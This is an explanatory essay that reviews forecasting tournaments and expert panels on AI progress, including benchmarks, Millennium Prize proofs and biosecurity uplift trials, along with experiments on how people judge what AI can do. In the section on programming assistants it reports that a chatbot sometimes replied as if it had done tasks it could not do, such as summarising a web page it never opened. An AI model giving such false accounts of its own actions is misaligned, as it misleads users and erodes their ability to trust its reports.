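The Brier score is the usual way to score forecasts on yes-or-no questions. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so 0 is a perfect score and 1 is the worst possible. If the event happened, a 60% forecast scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 and a 20% forecast scores 0.64. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes 20% can expect an average score of 0.16 by saying so, 0.20 by saying 0% and 0.25 by saying 50%.

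A bad score on one question is weak evidence of a bad forecaster. Events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five, and if they never happened, 20% would be too high. Showing that someone is miscalibrated takes a series of forecasts on reasonably independent questions. If four AI benchmarks all rise whenever a better model appears, forecasts about them provide closer to one question's worth of evidence than four.

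When the answer is a number, forecasters usually give a median, the value they think the outcome is equally likely to land above or below. A single result above the median therefore doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. Five in a row would be suspicious, because with well-calibrated medians and independent questions that happens only once in 32 times.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

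Between June and October 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts to answer 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record in forecasting competitions, mostly about geopolitics. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 questions were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what then happened in AI.

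| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters were further off in every row. On average, they assigned a probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, while the experts assigned 24.6%. The size of the error varied a lot between questions. The experts gave the QuALITY result 43.5%, so it hardly surprised them, but on the Olympiad both groups came close to the worst possible Brier score (0.95 for superforecasters and 0.84 for experts).

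The experts' better record on AI may partly reflect specialists' optimism about their own field, because experts also expected more of the technology than superforecasters did on the climate questions, where they were less accurate. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture almost twice as much carbon dioxide from the air as superforecasters did, and both forecasts were more than 30 times too high. The groups could also be small, with only five domain experts answering one of the tournament's AI questions.

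Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the number of questions about unlikely events and slow-moving quantities. AI benchmark results changed quickly, and a prediction of no change would have been badly wrong. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the medians still did not clearly beat trend extrapolation.

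### The LEAP panel

The institute's later project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), surveys the same people every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same surveys.

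The public expects less progress than the experts on roughly 70% of the questions that allow a comparison. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of problems that might each take a mathematics doctoral student several days, the median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. The two groups' forecasts still overlap a great deal. Murphy and colleagues calculate that a randomly chosen expert is 16% more likely than chance to predict faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public, which is 58 times in 100 if chance means one in two.

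Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* badly misreports one of the panel's forecasts. It gives 80% as the share of US work hours that AI will assist by 2030, but the median expert's forecast in Murphy and colleagues' report is 18%. They describe the forecast as roughly four times the current level, which fits a rise from 4.1% to 18%, while a rise to 80% would be twentyfold. If AI ends up assisting 40% of work hours, readers of the Index will think the experts forecast twice the actual share, when the median forecast was less than half of it.

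Several of the panel's forecasts can already be scored, at least provisionally. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI scored 40% on FrontierMath at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Only 23% of the experts had expected a score of 90% or more by 2030. Todd, a panel member who was more bullish than most of the others, had predicted 32% for the end of 2026.

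Forecasters similarly underestimated scores on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a coding benchmark, though the evidence is weaker. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert in late 2025 predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. But a reader pointed out that this was five problems out of 15. Four earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. With so few problems, one lucky solution moves the score by almost seven points. The survey question also counts the best score by any model, on a set of problems that changes over time, so luck can raise the answer but never lower it. Forecasters who considered only the models' ability, and not luck, would have guessed too low.

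The evaluation organisation METR measures how long a software task, in human working time, a model can complete at a given success rate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026 the median expert expected that length to reach 3.4 hours at 80% success by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

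Forecasters may well have underestimated how much people used AI at work while overestimating how fast that use was growing. According to Todd, most forecasters expected AI to assist 4% of work by the end of 2025, and it assisted 5.7%. However, LEAP had told its panellists that the level in November 2024 was 2%, a number from an early version of a paper that later gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. Panellists who answered 4% were therefore predicting a doubling. If the 5.7% is comparable with the revised midpoint, the real increase was about 40%. A better starting statistic would have corrected the underestimate of use more easily than a better understanding of AI would have.

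Checking long-range forecasts early also creates a bias. A record score can only go up, so a forecast for 2030 can prove too low as early as 2026, but it can't prove too high until the end of 2030. Early checks will therefore find mostly underestimates even if the panel is well calibrated. This bias can't fully explain the FrontierMath result, because scores would seldom pass a well-calibrated panel's 2030 medians within about a year. But it is a good reason to wait before declaring, as Todd nearly does, that almost everyone underestimated AI on almost everything.

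Experts and superforecasters on the LEAP panel have raised their estimates of AI's importance. Panellists were asked twice, about nine months apart, how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where 8 is the "technology of the century", such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's barely moved. The superforecasters, whose forecasts had been furthest below the outcomes in the earlier tournament, raised their estimates the most.

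### The Millennium Prize forecast

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute named seven unsolved questions as the Millennium Prize Problems. Mathematicians had solved only one of them when LEAP asked experts whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) collected answers from 277 experts between 18 August and 15 September 2025. The median expert gave a 60% chance that this would happen by 2040. A quarter of experts gave more than 81%, and another quarter gave less than 30%.

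The first solution came within a year. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented an AI-generated proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down, with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous problem on the list. Williams reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs.

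The panel's 60% forecast for a solution by 2040 is consistent with the first one coming in 2026, and its Brier score of 0.16 is better than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would get. The timing fits the panel's forecasts much less well. Aigazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030*, a news summary, gives the panel's probability of a solution by the end of 2030 as 20%. Spread evenly over the five years from 2026, that is about 4% for 2026, when the first solution came.

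An event with a 4% chance sometimes happens, but when it does, it should change people's beliefs. Suppose a slow view of AI gives a 4% chance of a solution in the first year, and a fast view gives 40%. If the solution arrives that year, a reader who had thought the slow view nine times as likely to be right should now think the two about equally likely, because the solution was ten times as probable on the fast view. A reader who had started at 99 to one should still favour the slow view by about ten to one. How much one early success should change someone's view therefore depends on what else they know, including the FrontierMath scores, which had also favoured the fast view for months.

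Other forecasts were further off than the panel's. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of this kind. Todd himself put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027. Even people at OpenAI, the first company to solve the problem, were surprised. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI set a new model to work on all six remaining problems on 1 September, a week before it announced the proof. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said OpenAI researcher Noam Brown.

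### A question that measured something else

LEAP's most criticised question described three scenarios for 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress. It asked panellists what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match. Murphy and colleagues first reported the average expert's answers, 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one, as the chances that those scenarios would happen.

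Forecasting a share of votes is different from forecasting a probability. A panellist who is sure that progress will land halfway between two scenarios and split the panel evenly would answer 50%. So would one who thinks it equally likely that everyone will pick the first scenario or that everyone will pick the second, although the first panellist sees no chance that the panel will agree on either. Critics made this point on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, and the Forecasting Research Institute accepted it. Commenters under the institute's *Introducing LEAP* thanked it for rewording both the report and the announcement. In the corrected wording, the average expert thinks that 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario.

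The critics also objected that even the slowest scenario on offer assumed a great deal, such as AI that could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" also covers slower outcomes, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. The objection has weakened for software since 2025, given METR's May 2026 result of three hours at 80% success. But the slow scenario also included household robots that load dishwashers, and Murphy and colleagues summarised it as a plateau close to current abilities. Their 28% is therefore a poor measure of how many experts expected AI to stall, whether read as a probability or as a share of votes.

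Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) made a related complaint about a later wave, arguing that the institute's blog post left out nuance from the full report. Good Judgment works with superforecasters and has an interest in how people describe them. Still, both complaints are about turning a panel's answers into a sentence journalists can quote, and the 80% in the AI Index shows what can happen at the next step.

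### Forecasters who expected fast progress

People who already thought AI was moving quickly forecast benchmark scores much more accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored the forecasts of 421 people who had answered a survey by the AI Digest, a group that explains AI trends to the public. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were almost exactly right on a set of machine-learning research problems and too low on two other benchmarks. They overestimated the score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, by seven points.

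The respondents' biggest miss on a benchmark was on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, where they predicted 62% and AI reached 82%. Some had reasoned that developers would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny. They were forecasting disclosure as well as capability, so they might have judged AI's hacking ability accurately but been wrong about what companies would publish.

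These forecasts covered only about a year, which makes them easier than the tournament's. They still show that the underestimation in the tournament and LEAP depended on who was answering. A panel of officials or hospital managers would probably not resemble readers of an AI newsletter.

The best-known forecast that seemed to overestimate AI progress is AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that quantitative progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later revised this to about 75%, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put it at 70% to 90%. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) had calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that reality was five months ahead of the scenario on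 one measure, how much AI was speeding up AI development. That calculation rests on METR's rough estimate for a single company, and it measures something different from the earlier gradings. The February figures supported critics who called the scenario overhyped, but by the end of the year those critics would have needed newer evidence.

### Two biosecurity studies

Two studies of biological risk are often set side by side, because forecasters seem to have made opposite mistakes in them.

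For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters when AI would match a top team of virologists in a written test on troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most expected it after 2030. When the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran the comparison, they found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached that level by April 2025, within months of the survey.

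The error affected how the experts judged the danger. The median expert put the yearly risk of a major human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising fivefold to 1.5% if AI could match the virologists. The experts treated AI reaching that level as a remote possibility when it was about to happen.

The second study concerned people rather than models. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks over eight weeks using either the internet alone or the internet and language models from mid-2025. Before the results were known, 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists predicted what share of each group would complete all three of the most important tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues compared the median forecasts with the results in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

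| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' forecast | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Forecasters expected language models to raise the success rate by about 15 points, but the trial found a decrease of 1.4 points, which was not statistically significant. These figures are the differences between the two columns. People quote the result as "27% forecast, 5% found", but both numbers are success rates in the group that had language models, not gains from using them.

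Forecasters also overestimated novices working without AI by about five points, so roughly a quarter of the gap between 27% and 5.2% had nothing to do with AI. The virologists show this most clearly. Their forecasts were the furthest off both with and without AI, but they expected language models to raise the success rate only from 30% to 40%, a smaller proportional gain than the doubling the superforecasters expected. Their main mistake was underestimating how hard their own craft is for beginners, though this conclusion is tentative because the sample included only 17 virologists.

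The trial's percentages are also imprecise, because they correspond to only about five successes in one group and four in the other. The true success rate with language models could plausibly be anywhere between about 2% and 13%. That rules out the median forecast of 27% but not a modest benefit. Because nearly everyone failed, the success rates also reveal little about whether language models helped some people get further without finishing.

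### Do people underrate scores and overrate benefits?

Together, the two studies suggest that people generally underestimate how well AI will do on tests and overestimate how much it will help anybody. This is plausible because doing well on a written test takes knowledge, which language models have plenty of, while laboratory work also takes manual skill and the ability to notice when something has gone wrong. Someone who infers practical help from a test score overlooks those requirements. In other trials of practical benefit, people have also overestimated the help they got.

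These two studies are weak evidence for the rule, though. Forecasters gave a date in the first study and a percentage in the second. A date can prove too late within months, but it takes years to find out that one was too early, so only the first kind of error could show up so soon. In the second study, forecasters had to predict how novices would cope as well as what AI would add. The comparison also can't show whether the errors differed because one study was about a test and the other about a benefit, or because one involved computer work and the other physical work. Forecasters in the Persuasion Tournament also overestimated hydrogen production and carbon capture, which didn't involve AI, so people may generally be too hopeful about anything that has to work outside a computer.

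Revenue forecasts, by contrast, have been too low. The AI Digest's respondents expected the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached $30.4 billion. One respondent wrote on the AI blog Planned Obsolescence that her own forecasts had been somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue, the reverse of the rule. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, according to Todd, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. Revenue doesn't measure benefit directly, since companies can pay for systems that do little for them, and many managers say they struggle to measure what they are getting. But if people generally overrated AI's practical value, they would probably overestimate what customers would pay for it.

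The evidence is divided even on biological risk. The AI Digest's respondents gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from "medium" to "high" during 2025, and it did. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that the respondents underestimated how much AI could help non-experts, which is almost the opposite of what Active Site's trial suggests. The higher rating and the trial's result are compatible, because OpenAI was rating newer models than those used in the trial, and a developer may raise a rating as a precaution, without evidence that novices succeed more often.

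To test the rule fairly, researchers would ask the same forecasters to predict a model's score on a task and, for the same date, how much better people do that task with the model's help. No one has yet done this for laboratory work, but Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters what a repeat of the trial would find. After learning the results, the forecasters cut their estimates sharply, and they now expect 7% of novices with language models to succeed in a 2026 trial and 11% in 2030. A repeat with current models would show whether the new estimates are too low.

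## Experiments on how people infer what an AI can do

Most people guess how well an AI system will do on a new task from the few answers they have seen it give, rather than from benchmark scores. This kind of guess usually works when judging other people, since anyone who can solve a hard calculus problem can almost certainly add up a restaurant bill. It is less reliable for AI. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, point out that ChatGPT passed a business-school exam but failed to count the r's in "strawberry". Researchers call this uneven boundary between what AI can and can't do the "jagged frontier".

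### The human generalisation function

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people infer what a language model can do. They asked online participants how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how a model had answered a different question and let them revise their estimate. The "human generalisation function" is the rule that connects the answer someone has seen to their new estimate. Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 examples, with questions from 79 benchmark tasks in subjects such as law, literature and mathematics. They did not tell participants which model had answered.

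For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, participants did not change their estimate, so Vafa and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, on the responses to find pairs more likely to change people's minds. On new pairs, BERT could usually predict which ones would. It predicted a change of belief more often after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%). For example, a right answer to a basic question about colour was unlikely to change anyone's view of whether the AI could answer a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to.

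People can get more wrong answers from a better model if they generalise incorrectly about what it can do. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Someone who tries the first might use it only for arithmetic and never get a wrong answer. The same person might conclude that the second is good at all mathematics. If a third of their questions are then about single-variable calculus, a third of the answers will be wrong.

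To see whether this happens in practice, Vafa and colleagues took eight models from 2023 or earlier and compared their answers with people's expectations. They did not ask people for those expectations, but used BERT to estimate what people would believe after seeing one answer. If b is the estimated belief that the model will succeed, and y is 1 when it succeeds and 0 when it fails, each prediction scores

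y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

They averaged these scores and rescaled them to lie between 0 and 1. The weight α is how much more a failure matters than a success. It corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when they think its chance of success is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99.

| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B), a small model | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
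| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, had the best score at the 50% and 90% thresholds and the worst at 99%. This is probably because a capable model usually gets the first question right, which raises people's expectations for related questions, including those it will fail. For instance, Llama-2 (70B) correctly worked out an economic quantity and then got a simple sum wrong. People who had seen the first answer had become more confident that the model would get the sum right.

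The reversal is small, though, with all eight models scoring between 0.379 and 0.392 at the 99% threshold. Because of the rescaling, this score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the model on the questions it got wrong, and hardly at all on how many it got wrong. GPT-4's users could therefore be slightly more overconfident about each question it failed and still encounter far fewer failures. The result suggests that GPT-4's failures were no easier to foresee than a weaker model's, but it doesn't show that a hospital would have been safer with Alpaca.

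### Judging AI by what people find difficult

Dreyfuss and Raux think people misjudge what AI can do because they assume that whatever is hard for humans is hard for AI. The assumption makes sense for human pupils. Suppose a strong pupil gets 99% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right, while a weak pupil gets 80% and 20%. The weak pupil is 20 times as likely as the strong one to fail an easy question, but only twice as likely to fail a hard one, so a teacher who sees a pupil fail an easy question has good reason to think the pupil is weak. If an AI system fails easy and hard questions equally often, failing an easy question is no stronger evidence of low ability than failing a hard one.

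In their model of this error, the difficulty people expect AI to have with a task is a weighted average, λ times its difficulty for humans plus (1 − λ) times its real difficulty for AI. The weight λ measures how much people project human difficulty onto AI, from 0 (no projection) to 1 (they expect AI to find the task exactly as hard as humans do).

Dreyfuss and Raux tested how people predict ChatGPT's performance, using 414 multiple-choice mathematics questions from international school tests. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT, based on GPT-3.5, got 82% right, and adults got 67%. ChatGPT failed about as often on the questions people found easy as on those they found hard. Dreyfuss and Raux then paid 911 participants to predict ChatGPT's results and 222 to predict a random person's. For every ten-point rise in the share of people who got a question wrong, predicted success fell by about 6.5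 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. Participants therefore expected difficulty to affect ChatGPT about half as much as a person, though it had little or no effect on ChatGPT's actual results. On the podcast Colloquy, Raux said this leads people to overestimate AI on easier problems and underestimate it on harder ones.

In a further experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux had participants decide 60 times whether to give a question to a person or to AI, and showed them each time whether their choice had succeeded. People got 78% of the easy questions right and 23% of the hard ones, while AI got 66% of both, so the best policy was to give AI only the hard questions. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for everything and 55% found the best policy. When the same AI was presented as a neutral "black box", 15% ended up choosing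 it for everything and 73% found the best policy.

Each group had fewer than 60 people, and Dreyfuss and Raux had picked the questions to make overuse of AI likely. Overuse also reduced success less than underuse. With equal numbers of easy and hard questions, giving everything to AI succeeds 66% of the time, compared with 72% for the best policy and about 50% for giving everything to people. Still, after 60 rounds of feedback, many participants had not worked out what the AI was good at, and the chatbot-like presentation seems to have made that harder.

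Researchers can make the same mistake. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a paper on using language models in place of people in experiments, warns that when models and humans give similar answers on one task, researchers may expect them to do so on related tasks. But a model that can define a metaphor, for example, may be poor at spotting one.

### Whether newer experiments agree

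Later evidence on failures at easy tasks is mixed. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) reports experiments in which participants rated an AI that looked for people near railway tracks. Ratings fell by about 30 points when the AI missed someone who was barely visible, and by about 12 points more when a human would easily have seen the person. This fits the idea that people judge AI by what humans find difficult, although most of the drop came from missing anyone at all.

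Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, expected failures on easy tasks to put people off an AI tool more than failures on hard ones, but found no significant difference. They showed 577 US adults ten attempts by a tool to draw diagrams. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded. Bids averaged 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complex ones.

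The null result doesn't overturn the earlier work. On a questionnaire, participants expected AI to be significantly less useful after easy failures. The failures also followed an obvious pattern, and Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind an AI's strange weaknesses as long as they can see where they are.

The bids may also show that participants underestimated the tool. Someone who cared only about the average payoff would bid 45 cents for a tool that succeeds nine times in ten and 25 cents for one that succeeds half the time. Participants bid an average of 27 cents after seeing one failure in ten and 21 cents after seeing five. The first group therefore bid as if the chance of success were 54%, and the higher error rate lowered bids by 6 cents instead of 20. Some of the shortfall is probably ordinary caution, and since participants had to write their own prompts, they may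 have doubted themselves more than the tool.

Anthis and colleagues inserted the failures deliberately, so their result does not depend on how good any particular model was. The comparisons by Vafa and colleagues and by Dreyfuss and Raux do depend on this, because they used models from 2023 or earlier, and no one seems to have repeated either with current ones. People may well still generalise from AI as they would from a person. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found a related habit with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. People expected the choices it made on a user's behalf to be much closer to human choices than they were. But how far generalising this way misleads people depends on which tasks AI fails, and that has changed a great deal. If a model gets nearly every school mathematics question right, people can hardly overestimate it on the easy ones, and anyone who expects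 it to struggle with the hard ones will underestimate it.

### Treating AI as equally able at everything

In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) found that people expect an AI system's ability in one area to predict its ability in others. In January 2023 they gave 203 US participants 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of a partner, either another person or an AI system. Kelly and colleagues had matched the AI and human partners to be about equally accurate on each topic.

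Participants who received no feedback thought that AI would beat their own score by 3 points out of 12, and that another person would beat it by 0.8. When participants saw the real scores, their estimates moved closer to those scores within four to six sets, then mostly stopped improving. After 16 sets, they still rated a strong AI partner about 0.6 points above an equally strong human.

Participants also expected an AI partner that was good at one topic to be good at the others, much more than they did with a human partner. Kelly and colleagues call this a "general intelligence" bias, because the AI and human partners actually varied across topics by almost the same amount. Participants noticed some differences between topics, but their estimates stayed too close to the AI's overall average, so they underrated it on its best topics and overrated it on its worst.

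Kelly and colleagues' result is compatible with Vafa and colleagues' finding that one answer usually does not change people's beliefs about an unrelated question. A single answer is weak evidence about anything, while a score out of 12 is stronger evidence. Kelly and colleagues also found only that people link an AI's abilities more closely than they link a person's. That finding fits Anthropic's survey, in which many Americans rated AI differently on different tasks.

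### First impressions

Early failures can lead people to underestimate what an AI can do. In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) asked people to check whether cooks in videos were following kitchen rules, with help from a system that recognised actions and objects. Everyone checked the same rules in different orders, including some that involved things the system recognised well and some that involved things it often got wrong.

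Participants who saw the system's weaknesses first went on to underestimate it. Those who saw its strengths first understood better what it could do, but they relied on it too much and made significantly more errors. The first group made fewer errors probably because their doubts led them to check the videos themselves.

Telling the sceptical group how good the system was might have made their beliefs more accurate but their work worse, so correcting people's beliefs may not improve their decisions. The result comes from a video-recognition tool that predates today's chatbots, and participants could check its answers by watching the video. Underestimating a system would do more harm where checking is slow or needs an expert.

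### Algorithm aversion and appreciation

Psychologists studied how people react to machine errors well before chatbots became popular. In 2015 Dietvorst and colleagues described "algorithm aversion", in which people who see an algorithm make a mistake abandon it more readily than they would a human adviser. In 2019 Logg and colleagues described the opposite, "algorithm appreciation", in which people prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's.

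Later studies suggest that both reactions occur under different conditions. According to Anthis and colleagues, reliance depends on whether people think a task is objective or subjective, whether they can override the algorithm, and whether they have been told it is a novice or an expert. People tend to expect more of AI on objective tasks such as recalling facts, which may be one reason Kelly and colleagues' participants thought so highly of an AI trivia partner. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that projection could produce both reactions, because success on something humans find hard raises trust too far and a silly mistake lowers it too far.

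Seeing an AI make errors also affects how people judge it, but doesn't always turn them against it. Even after repeated feedback on a weak AI partner, Kelly and colleagues' participants rated it about 0.2 points above an equally weak human. However, they were estimating scores, while aversion is about whether people use a tool. Someone could think a tool is better than a colleague and still prefer to ask the colleague. Anthis and colleagues' experiment doesn't resolve this, because it had no human adviser for comparison. Much of the older evidence comes from tools that gave a single number or a yes-or-no recommendation, and it is unclear how far that evidence applies to systems that write essays or programs.

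### When readers can't tell whether an answer is right

In most of these experiments, participants could find out whether the AI had succeeded. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash or a fever usually can't, so they have to judge the answer by how it reads.

Dreyfuss and Raux ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about conception, pregnancy and raising children. They showed 905 current or expectant parents real conversations in which Dewey misunderstood the question. Half saw misunderstandings that a person might have made, and half saw stranger ones. For example, if a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to fit the seat is a reasonable misunderstanding, while advice on baby food is not. Other parents had rated both kinds of answer as equally useless.

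The strange answers lowered parents' belief in Dewey's performance by 80% more than the reasonable ones did. Afterwards, 39% of the parents who had seen strange answers chose a link to Dewey over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who had seen reasonable ones. Only 1.3% of the first group (about six people) and 3.3% of the second (about fifteen) then used Dewey. Raux said on Colloquy that people judged 95% of Dewey's answers helpful, so many of the parents who turned it down were probably underestimating it.

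The same habit could make people overestimate a medical chatbot. If readers lose trust mainly when an answer looks strange, a wrong answer that looks sensible will do little to reduce their trust. Steyvers and colleagues found that confident-sounding explanations can make people trust a model too much. The Dewey experiment did not test this, because parents could see that the answers were useless. A proper test would give patients a mix of correct medical answers and plausible but incorrect ones, and compare their ratings with doctors'.

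### What users of programming assistants get wrong

Programmers can run the code a chatbot gives them, so they should find it easier to discover its limits. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) looked for mistaken expectations in 11,429 conversations about Python programming. The conversations took place between April 2023 and May 2024 on a free chatbot that used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The chatbot could not browse the web, run code, open files or remember earlier conversations.

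In 450 conversations, about 4% of the total, the user asked for something that assumed the chatbot had an ability it lacked, such as fetching data from a web address. This figure is a poor guide to how many users misunderstood the chatbot. Some of these users may just have been testing it, and O'Brien and colleagues counted only eight kinds of misconception that show up clearly in a written request. They left out others that they could not reliably identify, such as the belief that a chatbot can tell whether a program works without running it.

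The chatbot's replies often made the problem worse. It explicitly refused in only a minority of these conversations, and sometimes it replied as if it had done what the user asked. A user who shares a link and gets a convincing summary of a page the chatbot never opened will think it read the page, and will expect it to read the next link too.

Many of these expectations would be correct today, since chatbots commonly search the web and run code. Someone who learned in 2023 that chatbots can't open links may now underestimate them. O'Brien and colleagues note that even at the time, what a chatbot could do depended on the product and the subscription, because OpenAI first offered code execution only to paying users who switched it on.

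Users also differ in whether they attribute failures to their own prompts or to the AI. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 students use Microsoft's assistant Copilot in a web browser. The students often blamed their own prompts for poor answers, which would let them go on overestimating Copilot. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier work in which non-experts mistook failures caused by their prompts for limits of the model, which would lead them to underestimate it.

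Most of the students thought of Copilot as a search engine that summarises what it finds, which is roughly how it works. But this led many of them to expect the same answer whenever they repeated a question, and to treat a citation as proof without opening it. One student who asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme opened a link and found a page about talking to people in distress. The study appeared in 2026, but Copilot was running on GPT-4, so the study is weak evidence of how often newer assistants give bad citations.

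### AI literacy and willingness to use AI

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found that people who know less about AI are keener to use it, even though they rate it as less capable than better-informed people do. A higher estimate of AI's capability therefore does not explain their keenness.

When Tully and colleagues gave 234 students a 25-question test about AI, the students with lower scores were more willing to use a chatbot for written assignments. The effect was modest, as ten more correct answers went with a drop of about half a point on a five-point scale. In four surveys, between 64% and 74% of respondents predicted the opposite, that people who know more about AI would want to use it more. All 36 executives at an insurance company said they would aim AI products at knowledgeable customers.

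Tully and colleagues argue that people who don't know how AI works are more interested in it because it seems more magical to them. In a study of 1,000 people, those with lower scores felt more awe at AI, which accounted for their greater interest, even though they also feared it more. Low scorers were keener than high scorers on AI for tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as a sense of humour, but less keen on it for tasks that seem to need only logic or calculation.

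These results fit Anthropic's finding that people are more willing to use AI for tasks they think it does well. When Tully and colleagues took perceived capability and fear into account, the link between low AI literacy and enthusiasm became stronger. Believing that AI is capable can make people more willing to use it, while knowing how it works makes them less willing.

A manager therefore can't assume that the employees most eager to use AI are the ones who overestimate it. Tully and colleagues did not compare anyone's ratings with what AI could do, so their results also don't show that people with low AI literacy underestimate it. They measured what people already knew without teaching them anything, so it is uncertain whether a course on how AI works would raise people's opinion of its abilities or make them less keen to use it.

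## Trials that compare believed with measured benefit

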